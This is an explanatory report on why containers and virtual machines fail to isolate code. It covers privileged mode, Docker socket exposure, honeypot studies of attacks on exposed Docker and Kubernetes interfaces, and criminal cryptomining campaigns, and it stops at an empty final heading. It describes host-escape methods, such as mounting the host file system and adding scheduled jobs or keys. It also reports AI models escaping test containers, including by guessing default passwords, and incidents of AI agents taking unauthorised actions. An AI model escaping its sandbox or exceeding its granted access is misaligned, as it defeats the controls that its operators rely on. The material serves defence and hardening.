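# Misconfiguration and Novel Exploits as Causes of Isolation Failure in Containers and Virtual Machines

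## How containers and virtual machines separate code from its host

Containers and virtual machines both run software on a computer while keeping it apart from the rest of that computer. A virtual machine imitates a complete computer and runs its own operating system. A container is lighter because it is an ordinary running program, and the operating system already on the machine restricts what that program can see and do. Cloud companies use both to rent one physical machine to many customers. Software teams use them to build and test code, and developers of AI agents use them to isolate the commands that an agent writes and runs.

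The host is the machine, physical or virtual, whose operating system runs the containers. An isolation failure occurs when code reaches a file, system, network or identity that its container or virtual machine should have kept from it. An escape is an isolation failure in which the code gains control of its host. Many isolation failures are not escapes. A program that reads a customer database over a network connection left open by mistake has not accessed the host, but it may do more damage than an escape would have.

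Wheeler (2014), in *Cloud Security*, compares containers and virtual machines with two older methods of isolation, physically separate machines and user accounts on one machine. The four differ mainly in how much they share. Separate machines share at most a network, virtual machines share hardware and the software that divides it up, and containers and user accounts share an operating system.

### A container is a restricted process

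The kernel is the program at the centre of every operating system. It controls the hardware, the files and the network, and it starts and stops all other programs. A running program, or process, can open a file or send a message only by making a system call, a request that the kernel carries out or refuses. Current Linux kernels have roughly 450 different system calls, according to HackerNoon's *Kubernetes Security Starts With the Syscall*.

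A container shares its host's kernel. *The Good, the Bad, and the Container* (Wiederhake, 2026) describes a container as "a process with extra namespaces" and mentions the oddity of finding a Fedora kernel underneath Ubuntu programs. The host's kernel handles every system call the container makes, so a flaw in any of those calls could let code escape from the container.

Suppose a website runs Python scripts from strangers, each in a fresh container on a Linux host, using Docker, a widely used program for building and running containers. The operator doesn't know what the scripts do and has to assume that some are hostile. Several separate kernel mechanisms isolate each script from the host. *Understanding and Hardening Linux Containers* (Grattafiori, 2016) lists namespaces, control groups, reduced administrator capabilities and mandatory access control. System-call filtering is another such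 mechanism.

Namespaces limit what the script can see. The kernel keeps a separate list of processes, network interfaces and mounted file systems for each container, so a script that lists running programs finds only those in its container, and one that opens the top-level directory finds the container's files instead of the host's. A user namespace does the same for identities, so a process can run as the administrator (root, in Linux) inside the container and as an account with no special rights outside it.

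Control groups cap the memory, processor time and number of processes that the script can use. If the script keeps consuming memory, it is killed when it reaches its limit, and the host keeps running. Control groups do not keep data confidential, so a script within these limits can still read any file that the other mechanisms leave open to it.

Unix systems traditionally gave full power to a single administrator account, root. Linux splits that power into several dozen capabilities, such as changing a file's owner, reconfiguring the network or loading new code into the kernel. A process can therefore be root inside its container while holding few or none of them. Some capabilities are dangerous even alone. A process that can load code into the kernel effectively controls the host, because the container shares the host's kernel. Another capability lets a process skip the permission checks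 on reading files. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes a test suite of 18 deliberately weakened containers and reports that an AI model used this capability alone to read a file on the host.

The system-call filter, seccomp, limits which system calls the script may make. HackerNoon estimates that a typical service in a container uses fewer than 50 distinct system calls once it is running, which leaves about 400 that it does not need and that may contain flaws. The filter can check which call a process makes and any plain numbers passed with it, but not text held in memory, such as a file name. It can therefore block all disk mounting, but it cannot allow access to one file and refuse access to another.

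Mandatory access control systems such as AppArmor and SELinux do that finer job. They apply rules that the host's administrator writes and that a process in the container cannot change, even as root. A rule might restrict every process in the container to files with a matching label, regardless of who owns the files.

Sources disagree about how much the filter and the access rules block. HackerNoon says Docker's default filter and access rules blocked two well-known escape flaws, from 2019 and 2022. Gravi (2026), in *Containers Are a Security Boundary (some assembly required)*, lists the same two among flaws that let attackers break out of correctly configured production containers. The two sources may be describing different set-ups. Kubernetes, the usual system for running containers across many machines, long left the system-call filter off unless the operator asked for it, so a container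 could follow its platform's defaults and still lack the filter.

### What the Python script can reach

The consultancy Xebia gives an example of a tightly restricted container, with no capabilities, a read-only file system, a non-root user, a system-call filter, and limits on memory and processes. An untrusted Python script running in it can still reach the following:

- The files that came with the container, including the Python interpreter and its libraries, for reading only.
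- 64 MB of temporary storage. The settings forbid running programs directly from there, although Python can still read a script from it and carry out the instructions.
- One processor core, 256 MB of memory and up to 100 processes.
- The host's kernel, through whichever system calls the filter allows.
- Whatever lies at the other end of the network.

Xebia's example keeps the container on Docker's ordinary bridge network, from which a container can normally reach the internet and the host's own network address. That is reasonable for a web server, but sound settings for an untrusted script would also remove network access or route it through a proxy that allows only a short list of destinations. The script could then attack the host only by exploiting a flaw in the kernel or the container software, provided the operator has given it no other access.

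### What a virtual machine changes

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, which GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, defines as the component that lets several "guest" operating systems run on a single physical device. When the Python script makes a system call inside a virtual machine, the guest kernel handles it rather than the host's. The guest can only use imitation hardware, such as a virtual disk and network card, and make a limited set of requests to the hypervisor.

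An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls the virtual machine but must still find a flaw in the hypervisor or the devices it emulates to reach the host. In a container, a single kernel flaw can be enough. Each virtual machine runs its own operating system, which takes up memory and lengthens start-up time. Stripped-down virtual machines (microVMs) such as Amazon's Firecracker reduce this overhead. Google's gVisor falls between containers and virtual machines, placing a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host kernel.

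Containers can run inside a virtual machine, and VMware, which makes virtualisation software, recommends this arrangement for stronger isolation. The virtual machine is then the containers' host, so a script that escapes its container gains control of the virtual machine but must still get past the hypervisor to reach the physical machine. Marchand and colleagues used this design to run their escape tests safely.

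### What the operator passes through the boundary

A container has to exchange information with the outside to be useful. The Python service must receive a script and return a result, and a more complex service will also need data, software packages and access to other systems. Each of these requires an opening, and the kernel or hypervisor enforces the boundary as configured, including its openings. Neither can distinguish a directory that the operator shared by mistake from one shared on purpose.

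Shared directories are the simplest case. Sharing an empty folder for results is harmless, but if the operator shares the host's configuration directory with write permission, the script can add a scheduled job that the host will run as administrator. Marchand and colleagues estimate that a professional could carry out that escape in under ten minutes. They give the same estimate for a container with access to the Docker socket, the local interface through which programs send commands to the Docker engine.

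Isolation failures caused by network routes and credentials are usually harder to notice. A route to an internal database exposes the database. A cloud key left among the script's settings lets the script, or anyone it sends the key to, act as the operator from any computer, even though the container remains intact. A virtual machine offers no more protection against these failures, because shared folders, routes and keys work the same way whichever kernel the script runs on.

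NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* makes three controls mandatory for AI coding tools: blocking network access to arbitrary sites, blocking file writes outside the working directory, and blocking writes to configuration files. All three limit what the tool can reach or change, while a separate kernel is only recommended. The guidance comes from NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The ranking suggests that the team considers excess access a more urgent risk than a shared kernel, though it rests on the team's experience rather than on a measurement and concerns tools that an outsider manipulates through planted text.

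### Five causes of failure

An isolation failure can have any of five causes, and each calls for a different repair.

| Cause | Definition | In the Python service | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | A setting, chosen or left in place by the operator, that grants access the intended policy would deny, with the software working as designed | The container has write access to the host's configuration directory | Change the setting |
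| Insecure default | A misconfiguration that the supplier ships and the operator must act to remove | The host's system image arrives with a published password | Change it on every machine, or persuade the supplier to ship something safer |
| Exposed credential | A password, key or token within the code's reach that opens something the policy would deny it | A cloud key sits among the script's settings | Remove the key, narrow its powers or shorten its life |
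| Known vulnerability | A software flaw that was already public when somebody used it | The host runs a kernel with a published escape flaw | Install the update |
| Zero-day | A software flaw that somebody used before its maker knew of it or had a fix | A script exploits a kernel flaw nobody has reported | None in advance; a second boundary limits the damage |

Marchand and colleagues draw a similar line between misconfigurations, which careful set-up removes, and known flaws, which need prompt patching. They leave out zero-days because a benchmark needs a fixed list. Ten of their 18 tasks have a number in the CVE catalogue, the public register of software flaws, and the other eight depend only on settings. One expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others checked the ratings. The settings tasks all score 3 or lower, and the tasks with a CVE number all score 3 or higher.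 The ratings measure how hard an opening is to use once it exists, not how often operators leave one.

The causes of isolation failure also overlap. While building the suite, Marchand and colleagues found that models skipped the intended weakness and logged in to the host over the network. The host was a virtual machine made with Vagrant, a tool for setting up such machines. Vagrant's standard images come with a well-known user name and password, which one model guessed. That login relied on both an insecure default and an exposed credential. Another model used a private key that Vagrant's makers publish. Vagrant normally replaces this key when the machine first starts, but the researchers' configuration had turned the replacement off, so the second login resulted from a misconfiguration.

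An unpatched kernel is harder to classify. If the kernel's developers have fixed a flaw upstream, in the original source code, but the host still runs the old version, the cause is a known vulnerability. The operator has left something unsafe in place, but a misconfiguration leaves the software working as designed, and a kernel that lets a container overwrite the host's files is not working as designed. The distinction matters in practice because an operator could check every setting on the machine, find all of them correct and still be open to attack. Flaws also accumulate in old software. One of the test suite's tasks used a 4.4.1 kernel because it had a particular published flaw, and a model escaped through a different one. Later releases in the same series had fixed both.

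Whether a flaw counts as a zero-day also depends on when it is used. Wiederhake lists a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel since 2011 and became public in 2026. It would have been a zero-day if an intruder had used it in 2015, but it is now a known vulnerability. A flaw that is public but has no fix yet meets both definitions. It fits better with the zero-days because the operator has no update to install.

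The other hard case is a documented feature that gives control of the host. A container that holds the Docker socket can make the engine start a second container with access to the host's entire disk. The engine is working as designed, so the behaviour has no catalogue number and a count of published flaws will miss it. Whether it is an isolation failure depends on the policy. If an operator gives the socket to a trusted management tool so that it can run the host, no isolation was intended and none has failed. The same setting on the Python service is a misconfiguration and, if a supplier's template put it there, an insecure default. The weakness of this scheme is that it depends on the operator's intent, which an investigator may have to reconstruct after the event.

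### The NCSC on containers as a boundary

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued guidance on separation in cloud services in 2022 and, according to LexisNexis (2024), on the secure use of containers on 2 February 2024. Marchand and colleagues summarise this guidance as saying that the separation a standard container gets from the kernel is generally too weak to be a strong security boundary on its own. They report that the NCSC recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and other privileges that the code does not need.

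Gravi objects to the common saying that containers are not a security boundary, calling it "technically defensible but practically sloppy". He accepts that a kernel flaw breaks a container's isolation where it would not break a virtual machine's. But he complains that people who repeat the phrase almost never say what they are comparing containers with. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the NCSC's position, because the NCSC explicitly compares containers with a hypervisor and keeps the container as an inner layer.

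On 20 August 2026 the NCSC added interim advice on AI agents, after several incidents in which AI models had taken unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC calls for robust sandboxes in higher-risk uses, network access denied by default where possible, and short-lived credentials limited to the task. It also warns that agents may escape by finding weaknesses in configuration as well as flaws in software. For the Python service, the two sets of advice together mean a virtual machine around the container, only the network access the scripts need, and no key inside that gives access to anything else. Adding the virtual machine would protect the host much better, but a stranger's script could still read the cloud key if the operator left it among the script's settings.

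## Privileged containers and shared host resources

Privileged mode switches off most of the restrictions that separate a container from its host. An operator can also lift restrictions one at a time by sharing a host directory with the container, letting it use one of the host's namespaces, or adding a single capability. These settings determine how far beyond the container an intruder can get after taking over the program inside it, but they don't give the intruder that initial access.

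### What privileged mode switches off

Docker normally gives a container 14 Linux capabilities. If the operator of the Python service starts its containers in privileged mode, they get every Linux capability, including those for mounting disks and loading code into the kernel.

Linux presents hardware to programs as special files called devices. A control-group rule normally limits a container to a few harmless ones, such as the source of random numbers. Privileged mode lifts that rule, so the container can access the host's disks. According to an older version of Docker's manual, preserved by Co-op Cloud, the container "can then do almost everything that the host can do".

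Privileged mode also removes the system-call filter, which by default blocks around 44 calls, according to Docker's documentation. In Kubernetes, a privileged container runs without a filter even if the operator has specified one. Privileged mode loosens the remaining restrictions, the AppArmor and SELinux rules, until the container has nearly the same access as a process outside it, according to the Docker documentation cited in VPNCentral's *Docker and Kubernetes Misconfigurations Are Being Abused to Compromise Host Systems*.

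A privileged container keeps its own process list, network and file tree, and any memory limit still applies, so a script that inspects its environment finds what appears to be an ordinary container. *Security Misconfigurations in Open Source Kubernetes Manifests* (Rahman, Shamim and colleagues) quotes an expert who called privileged mode "the most dangerous flag in the history of computing" because it preserves the illusion of a container while disabling the protection.

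Root inside a privileged container is in effect root on the host. Linux identifies root by the user ID 0, and unless the operator sets up a user namespace, the kernel treats root in the container and root on the host as the same user. The kernel therefore lets a script running as root in the container mount the host's main disk, because the script has the required user ID and capability, and no device rule, filter or access rule blocks it. The script can then change any file on the host, including the list of accounts and the scheduled jobs, without exploiting a software flaw.

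Extra rights also make other failures worse. *KubeCap* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning in the Kubernetes documentation that, without a user namespace, a root process that escapes its container may be root on the host and keeps the container's capabilities. The paper also describes earlier research on how one escape can spread through a cluster, the group of machines that Kubernetes manages. An attacker who controls one host can use the credentials of management containers running there to start containers on other hosts.

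### Narrower grants

Giving a container write access to a host directory can expose the host as much as privileged mode does if the directory holds the host's configuration, or hardly at all if it is a folder for results. Sharing the directory as read-only prevents the container from changing it, but the container can still read any passwords and keys inside.

A container that shares the host's process namespace can see every process on the machine, including those of other containers. It can read any password passed on a program's command line, and if it runs as root, it can usually stop other programs. Rahman and colleagues cite a warning in the Kubernetes documentation about combining this setting with tools that inspect running processes. With the SYS_PTRACE capability, which lets one process read and alter another's memory, the container could take over a program running on the host.

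A container that shares the host's network namespace can listen to traffic on the host's network interfaces and connect to services that the host offers only to local programs. Sharing the namespace doesn't by itself let the container change the host's files, but it can expose a flaw that does. *KubeFence* (2025) links the setting to CVE-2020-15257, a flaw in containerd, the program that starts containers for Docker and many Kubernetes systems. Containerd left a control channel open to anything in the host's network namespace, so a root process in a container sharing that namespace could use it to take control of the host.

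SYS_ADMIN, the broadest single capability, covers many administrative operations, including mounting file systems and creating namespaces. An older Red Hat guide advises against granting it unless the application specifically requires it. Docker's default system-call filter blocks the calls for detaching file systems and creating namespaces, but allows them once the container has SYS_ADMIN. The device rule still hides the host's disks, and on hosts with AppArmor, Docker's standard profile still refuses mounts. An attacker with SYS_ADMIN therefore usually needs one more loosened setting or a flaw to gain control of the host, whereas SYS_MODULE, the capability for loading code into the kernel, is sufficient by itself.

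The table orders these grants by how few further steps an attacker in the container needs to take control of the host, not by how often attackers use them.

| Grant | What it gives away | Who may need it |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | Control of the host | Tools that build images inside containers, some storage drivers |
| SYS_MODULE | Control of the host, by loading code into its kernel | Storage and network tools that install kernel drivers |
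| Writable host directory | Anything from one folder to control of the host | Storage drivers |
| SYS_ADMIN | Control of the host if another restriction is loose | Programs that mount file systems |
| Host process namespace | A view of every process, and control of the host when combined with SYS_PTRACE | Monitoring agents |
| Host network namespace | The host's traffic and local services | Network tools, log collectors |

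The risk of one setting can depend on which others are combined with it. NET_ADMIN, the capability for changing network settings, normally affects only the container's own network, but if the container shares the host's network namespace, it can use NET_ADMIN to change the host's network settings.

### Why operators grant them

Most of these settings exist because some software has to manage the host itself. A monitoring agent has to see a machine's processes to report on them, a storage driver attaches disks for other containers, and a network tool sets the routes those containers use. Rahman and colleagues found privileged mode in the manifests (the files that describe what Kubernetes should run) for a file server and a block-storage service, and host networking in the manifest for Filebeat, which collects logs.

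Docker intended privileged mode for building images inside containers. A build tool assembles a new file system and runs commands inside it, so it needs to mount file systems and create namespaces, which an ordinary container is not allowed to do. Newer build tools can do much of this inside a user namespace without privileged mode.

A much smaller grant would often be enough. Red Hat's guide gives the example of a time service, which needs only the SYS_TIME capability to set the clock. Even this capability affects the whole machine, because containers share the host's clock. Liu and colleagues built a tool that analyzes a program's source code to find which capabilities it uses. Across ten Kubernetes projects written in Go, the tool could remove an average of 55% of the capabilities. Liu and colleagues think developers grant unneeded capabilities to avoid debugging permission errors.

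The *CIS Kubernetes Benchmark*, a widely used security checklist, tells operators to "minimize" such containers rather than ban them, because some software needs these rights. It has separate entries for privileged mode, each of the host namespaces, added capabilities and host directories.

### How common the settings are

Rahman and colleagues collected 2,039 Kubernetes manifests from 92 open-source projects in November 2021, leaving out toy projects and those with fewer than five contributors. They wrote a program to search the files for 11 kinds of security misconfiguration and found that the most dangerous settings were rare.

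| Setting | Share of 449 manifests from GitLab | Share of 1,590 manifests from GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | 2.00% | 0.06% |
| SYS_ADMIN or SYS_MODULE | 2.67% | 0% |
| Host network namespace | 0.67% | 0.7% |
| Host process namespace | 0% | 0.3% |

These settings make up fewer than 5% of the 1,051 misconfigurations the study counted, while unencrypted web connections make up more than half. The GitLab rates come from only 21 projects, and the file server and the block-storage service mentioned above use images from the same publisher, so one or two projects may account for much of the difference between the columns. The study found four shares of the Docker socket but had no category for host directories in general.

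These settings are also easy to overlook. Before writing the program, two of the researchers read 1,796 other manifests by hand and listed every type of misconfiguration they saw. One of them, who had used Kubernetes for two years, missed five types, including host namespaces and dangerous capabilities, because he didn't know about those settings.

A larger and newer sample gave similar results. Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026), in *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, ran three scanners on 10,000 valid configuration files from GitHub, dated 2015 to 2024. The scanners found 14,375 distinct problems and rated 1.54% of them, about 220, as high severity. Privileged containers and unsafe host directories were common among the more serious findings. Even if each high-severity problem was in a different file, only about 2% of the files would have one.

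To see whether such faults disappear as software matures, the same researchers compared early and stable versions of 73 Helm charts, which are ready-made packages of Kubernetes configuration. The stable versions had fixed 55% of the faults in resource limits and health checks but only 16% of those in access and privileges. The charts came from the official Helm repository, which the Helm project closed in 2020, so this result describes older practices.

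Shared directories were far more common than privileged mode in the one study that counted both. *The Hidden Dangers of Public Serverless Repositories* (2025) reports 137 shared directories in Docker start commands, two uses of privileged mode and no uses of the host process namespace. The shared directories carry very different risks, since one command shares the developer's current project folder and another shares the Docker socket.

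Failing to tighten a container is much more common than deliberately loosening it. Liu and colleagues examined 150 open-source projects with containers and found that 75% didn't configure capabilities at all and only 19% dropped them all. Any capabilities a project doesn't configure depend on the software that starts the container. The default set is far less dangerous than SYS_ADMIN, but it typically includes NET_RAW, which lets a program forge network packets.

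### From public files to production

Operators may not run the settings that developers publish in public repositories. A company can override a published setting when it installs the software, or configure Kubernetes to reject privileged containers. Companies also write private manifests that researchers never see. *Closing the Gap* (2026) is a rare study of internal files, covering 11,470 Dockerfiles, the recipes for building container images, from a large company. A scanner found that 81.7% of them leave the program running as root. This suggests that weak settings aren't limited to hobby projects. However, a manifest can still change the user when the container starts, and root in an otherwise restricted container has far less access to the host than root in a privileged one.

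The choice of what to count matters even more. If one of a cluster's 200 workloads is a privileged storage driver that runs on every host, only 0.5% of the workloads are privileged, but every host has a privileged container. Similarly, misconfiguration rates can be low per file but high per cluster, partly because a cluster contains many files and one bad setting in any of them is enough for the cluster to count as misconfigured. *GenKubeSec* (2024) cites a study in which all 10,000 clusters had at least one misconfiguration and 65% had a high-severity one.

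Data from running systems avoids some of these problems. Fairwinds (2024), which sells Kubernetes management software, evaluated more than 330,000 workloads at hundreds of organisations. It reported that about 84% of the organisations allowed privileged mode in at most a tenth of their workloads, and the other 16% allowed it in between 11% and 20%. These figures count workloads that are allowed to use privileged mode, whether or not they do. Fairwinds (2023) reported that 87% of organisations had the setting "off". If the company used the same bands in both years, "off" was wrong for some of those organisations, which would have allowed privileged mode in up to a tenth of their workloads.

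Pelletier (2024), writing for Fairwinds, reports that a third of organisations had excessive privileges in more than half of their workloads. The check behind this figure flags workloads that lack protections such as a system-call filter or reduced capabilities, so it doesn't measure how many containers are privileged.

The newer fleet studies don't show how common privileged containers and shared host directories are. Wiz's *Securing the Container Frontier* (2025) reports a significant drop in the number of high-privilege pods (a pod is one or more containers that Kubernetes runs together) but gives no rate. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) covers thousands of organisations but measures software flaws, long-lived keys and network limits rather than privileged containers or shared directories.

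Privileged containers appear to be a small minority of workloads, based on the available rates, but those rates don't measure how many hosts run at least one. They also don't distinguish mistakes from deliberate choices, such as giving a storage driver only the rights it needs. Counts of manifests leave out privileged containers that attackers create through an open management interface.

### Privileged containers that run trusted code

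Running some trusted software in a privileged container adds little risk. A driver that manages the host's disks, for example, would need root rights anyway, so running it in a privileged container is about as risky as running it directly on the host.

Trusted code can stop behaving as the operator expects if an outsider exploits a flaw in it or someone alters it before it arrives. VPNCentral describes an incident in which attackers used a publisher's valid credentials to upload malicious versions of KICS, a security scanner made by Checkmarx, to Docker's public image library. The altered scanner still worked, but it could also secretly send data out. Operators who already trusted KICS had little reason to suspect the new version.

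In an ordinary container, such a program can steal the files and keys the operator gave it. In a privileged container, it can also take over the host and everything else running there. Monitoring agents and storage drivers usually run on every host in a cluster, so one bad update to a privileged agent could give an attacker control of all of them.

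## The Docker socket and exposed management interfaces

An intruder who can send commands to the Docker engine can take over the host, even if every container is tightly restricted. Programs on the host normally send these commands through the Docker socket, but the engine can also accept them over a network. Kubernetes has similar network interfaces that control many machines at once.

### Why the socket gives control of the host

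The Docker engine normally runs as root and carries out requests from any program that can write to the socket, without checking whether that program could have done the same thing itself. Suppose the operator of the Python service shares the socket with its containers so that scripts can start helper containers. A hostile script can ask the engine for a container with the host's top-level directory attached, then use that container to change any file on the host. The limits on the first container don't prevent this, because the engine, not the script, starts the second one.

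Docker warns in its security documentation that "only trusted users should be allowed to control your Docker daemon" (the engine), because a user can share any host directory with a container without limiting the container's rights over it. Docker also warns that if a web service creates containers for its users and doesn't check its input, a user could make the engine create an arbitrary container without direct access to the socket.

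File permissions control who can use the socket. By default, it belongs to root and the `docker` group, which developers often join so they can run containers without an administrator password. According to Tenable's *1.1.2 Ensure only trusted users are allowed to control Docker daemon*, membership of the group is enough to gain elevated privileges on the host. Sharing the socket with a container as read-only stops the container from replacing the socket file but not from sending requests through it.

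Some trusted software needs the socket to start containers, and some AI agent tools mount it too. An operator can limit the damage by running the engine in rootless mode, as an ordinary user. A container with the host's files attached can then change only the files that user could change.

A software flaw can let an attacker send the Docker engine the same commands as a shared socket would. GCVE (2025), a public register of flaws, lists one in Docker Desktop, the edition for developers' own computers, that let containers send commands to the engine over an internal network. The flaw worked whether or not the user had enabled Docker's extra isolation or exposed the management interface.

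### Interfaces open to the network

To manage Docker from another computer, an operator can make the engine listen on a network port, usually 2375 for unencrypted connections or 2376 for encrypted ones. The engine's built-in identity check uses a client certificate, a file that proves who is connecting. Without that check, anyone who can connect has the same power as a program with access to the socket.

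Docker's documentation now requires certificates for network access, and the engine will not start if the operator exposes the interface without encryption. Docker also warns that a firewall that blocks other machines may not be enough, because containers on the host may still be able to reach the interface.

The Kubernetes API server controls the whole cluster, so an attacker with full access to it can start pods on any machine. Each machine also runs a kubelet, an agent that starts the pods assigned to that machine and can run commands inside them. The kubelet can offer a read-only port that lists the pods and their settings, which sometimes include passwords.

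Some operators expose these interfaces without knowing it. Spahn, Hanke and colleagues (2023), in *Container Orchestration Honeypot*, describe how an administrator can set up Ubuntu's recommended firewall without realising that another program has changed the underlying network rules. The researchers emailed the owners of exposed systems they had found and asked those who replied to fill in a survey. Few completed it, and none of those who did had exposed a Kubernetes interface on purpose.

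### The RAID 2023 honeypot

In a study presented at the RAID security conference, Spahn and colleagues built a honeypot, a bait system put online to record attacks, from 25 virtual machines. The machines ran real copies of Docker, Kubernetes and several workflow tools, which run series of jobs in containers. Each machine exposed a particular interface to the internet. The researchers put the machines on a university-owned network on 21 March 2022 and collected 94 days of attack data.

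All traffic passed through a gateway that decrypted and recorded it. Intruders could take over a machine and connect to the internet from it, but the researchers limited its bandwidth and blocked connections to the other machines and to the university. They also modified the Docker engine to log every container it started. After an attack, they restored the machine from a clean copy. If the same attack kept coming back, they added it to an exclusion list, and the engine answered later attempts with a fake network error.

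The first attackers arrived within minutes. The researchers recorded 191 attacks in total.

| Interface | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Docker, unencrypted port | 73 |
| Docker in rootless mode, unencrypted port | 65 |
| Docker, encrypted port, both modes | 4 |
| Kubernetes API server, three ports | 27 |
| Kubelet | 7 |
| Airflow, a workflow tool | 15 |

Most of the attackers wanted to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides its users' identities. In a typical attack on Docker, the attacker requested a container with the host's whole file system attached. The container was based on Alpine, a small and very common Linux image, which helped the attacker avoid attention because administrators look out for unfamiliar images. A script in the container then added a scheduled job or a login key to the host, installed a miner and sometimes searched for more victims. Some attackers also installed a rootkit,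 which alters the kernel to hide the intruder's programs.

The researchers linked about three quarters of the Docker attacks to known groups or their tools. Scripts carrying the banner of TeamTNT, a group that had announced its break-up and released its tools, accounted for 43%. Another 23% matched Kinsing and 8.5% matched Cetus. Both mined cryptocurrency inside an ordinary container without trying to take over the host, so an operator who watched only for escapes would have missed them.

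Rootless mode didn't deter attackers, since they couldn't detect it from outside, but it reduced the damage. None of the TeamTNT attacks that used Alpine infected a rootless host. Most attacks on rootless machines stayed inside the container, where a cryptocurrency miner can still use the processor. Rootless mode's drawbacks include fewer storage options, weaker control over resource limits and no support for AppArmor.

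On Kubernetes, attackers who reached the API server requested a cluster administrator certificate that would keep working after the operator closed the opening. They then started pods that mined cryptocurrency, some set to run on every machine in the cluster. Those who reached the kubelet listed the running pods and ran commands inside each one. By contrast, most of the attacks on Airflow came from people typing commands by hand. One intruder scanned the network, found that the machine was reporting to a monitoring server, and left.

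The researchers had also planted database passwords where anyone could read them through the kubelet, but nobody used them. The attackers may have wanted only processing power, which they could get without the passwords.

None of the attackers needed a zero-day. Those who attacked Docker and Kubernetes used the interfaces as designed, while some who attacked Airflow tried published flaws in an old version that the researchers had installed for that purpose.

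The exclusion list kept a few persistent attackers from dominating the data, so the machines received more attempts than the 191 counted. The Kubernetes and Airflow machines used the same modified engine, so the list may also have blocked attacks on them that relied on a container already seen on Docker. The gap between 142 attacks on Docker and 34 on Kubernetes is therefore only a rough guide to what attackers prefer.

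### Later honeypots from security vendors

Most of the newer data comes from security vendors, which benefit if the threat looks large. ELLIO's *What Gets Deployed via Exposed Docker APIs*, apparently from spring 2026, covers a year of attacks on hundreds of bait systems. More than 1,000 internet addresses a day scanned for exposed engines, but only 20 operators created containers during the year. Some of the scanners are probably harmless. The non-profit Shadowserver Foundation, for example, checks engines' version numbers every day, and ELLIO lists that request as a typical sign of reconnaissance. ELLIO seems to count each attacking address as a separate operator, but several used the same control server, so there may have been fewer than 20 groups.

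The most common attack in ELLIO's data combined privileged mode with access to the host's whole file system, then downloaded more malware. ELLIO identified seven ways of profiting from a captured host:

- selling access to it
- controlling it by hand
- renting it out as a proxy, which hides where a customer's traffic comes from
- adding it to a botnet, a group of hijacked machines, to flood websites with traffic
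- mining cryptocurrency
- using it as part of a private network for other operations
- defacing it

Mining dominated the attacks on the 2022 honeypot, whereas miners are well down ELLIO's ranking of the programs that attackers installed. Mining may really have become less common, but the malware downloaders at the top of the ranking could also install miners.

*Off Your Docker* (Gilvarg, 2025) describes malware that Akamai's honeypots caught in August 2025. It mounted the host's file system, added a login key for the attacker and scheduled a job to block port 2375 every minute, which locked out rival attackers while the key preserved the attacker's own access. The malware then looked for other exposed engines and infected them in the same way. An earlier version, which Trend Micro reported in June 2025, had installed a miner. This one didn't, and Gilvarg suspects that its makers were building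 a botnet.

The vendors' results and the academic study agree that an attacker can find an open engine within minutes or hours and take control without exploiting a flaw. ELLIO concludes that "there is no vulnerability to patch". TechRadar's *Half of new Docker instances are attacked in under an hour* reports similar findings from an older set of honeypots run by Aqua Security, another vendor.

Honeypots like these can't measure how often open interfaces cause real compromises compared with stolen passwords or software flaws, because a honeypot that exposes only a Docker interface will attract only attacks on that interface. ELLIO's busiest operator also scanned for weaknesses in WordPress, Jenkins (a tool for building software) and several network products. A Docker honeypot would not record whether any of those attempts succeeded.

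The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) reports observations of the NadMesh botnet by XLab, a Chinese security laboratory. Docker's interface accounted for 30.31% of the exploit traffic that XLab saw from the botnet, Jenkins for 22.28%, and weak passwords on Telnet, an old remote-login service, for 10.36%. These figures cover attempts, not successful break-ins, and the sensors could record only attacks on services they offered or imitated.

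### Criminal campaigns from 2018 to 2026

Criminals have used exposed Docker engines since at least 2018, at first mainly to mine cryptocurrency. Paganini (2019) describes containers, discovered by Trend Micro, that mined Monero and used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find more victims. Groups soon began competing for the same machines. Remillano and Molina, in *Coinminer, DDoS Bot Attack Docker Daemon Ports*, describe malware that removed Kinsing, a rival piece of malware, from the host it infected.

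Attackers were still using much the same method in 2022, when the security company CrowdStrike found a cryptomining campaign called Kiss-a-dog that escaped its containers by mounting the host's files. The technique was already common among cryptominers, which CrowdStrike blamed partly on "a lack of innovation by attackers", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Kiss-a-Dog Cryptojacking Campaign Targets Docker and Kubernetes*.

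In early 2024, researchers reported two campaigns against Docker within weeks of each other. One made money from a traffic-exchange program, and the other, described in Darktrace's *The nine lives of Commando Cat*, mined cryptocurrency. That October, Trend Micro reported that attackers were installing the perfctl malware through privileged containers that shared the host's process namespace, according to ITPro's *Exploitation of Docker remote API servers has reached a "critical level"*. Kaspersky found a campaign that mined the cryptocurrency Dero and spread automatically between exposed Docker engines.

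More recent campaigns use compromised machines for more than cryptocurrency mining. ShadowV2, reported in September 2025, infected misconfigured cloud Docker hosts and rented them out for flooding websites with traffic, according to experts quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025). From December 2025, the group TeamPCP exploited exposed Docker and Kubernetes interfaces together with a recently published flaw in React, a web programming toolkit. The Hacker News' *TeamPCP Worm Exploits Cloud Infrastructure to Build Criminal Infrastructure* (2026) lists data theft, extortion, ransomware and mining among the group's aims. In Kubernetes clusters, the group's software placed a privileged pod on every machine, with access to the host's files.

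Two campaigns that became public in 2026 involve AI. NadMesh looks for exposed AI services and collects cloud keys and Kubernetes tokens, although most of its observed exploit traffic still went to older targets such as Docker and Jenkins. Carbonato, active from October 2024 to August 2026, enters through port 2375, as attackers did in 2019, and starts a privileged container. It then installs an open-source AI agent on the host, as SC Media's *New Carbonato botnet uses AI framework to target insecure Docker daemons* reports. Хакер's *Ботнет Carbonato использует ИИ для захвата незащищенных Docker-хостов* (2026) explains that a human operator sends the agent tasks over Telegram, and the agent chooses and runs the commands.

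### How many interfaces are exposed

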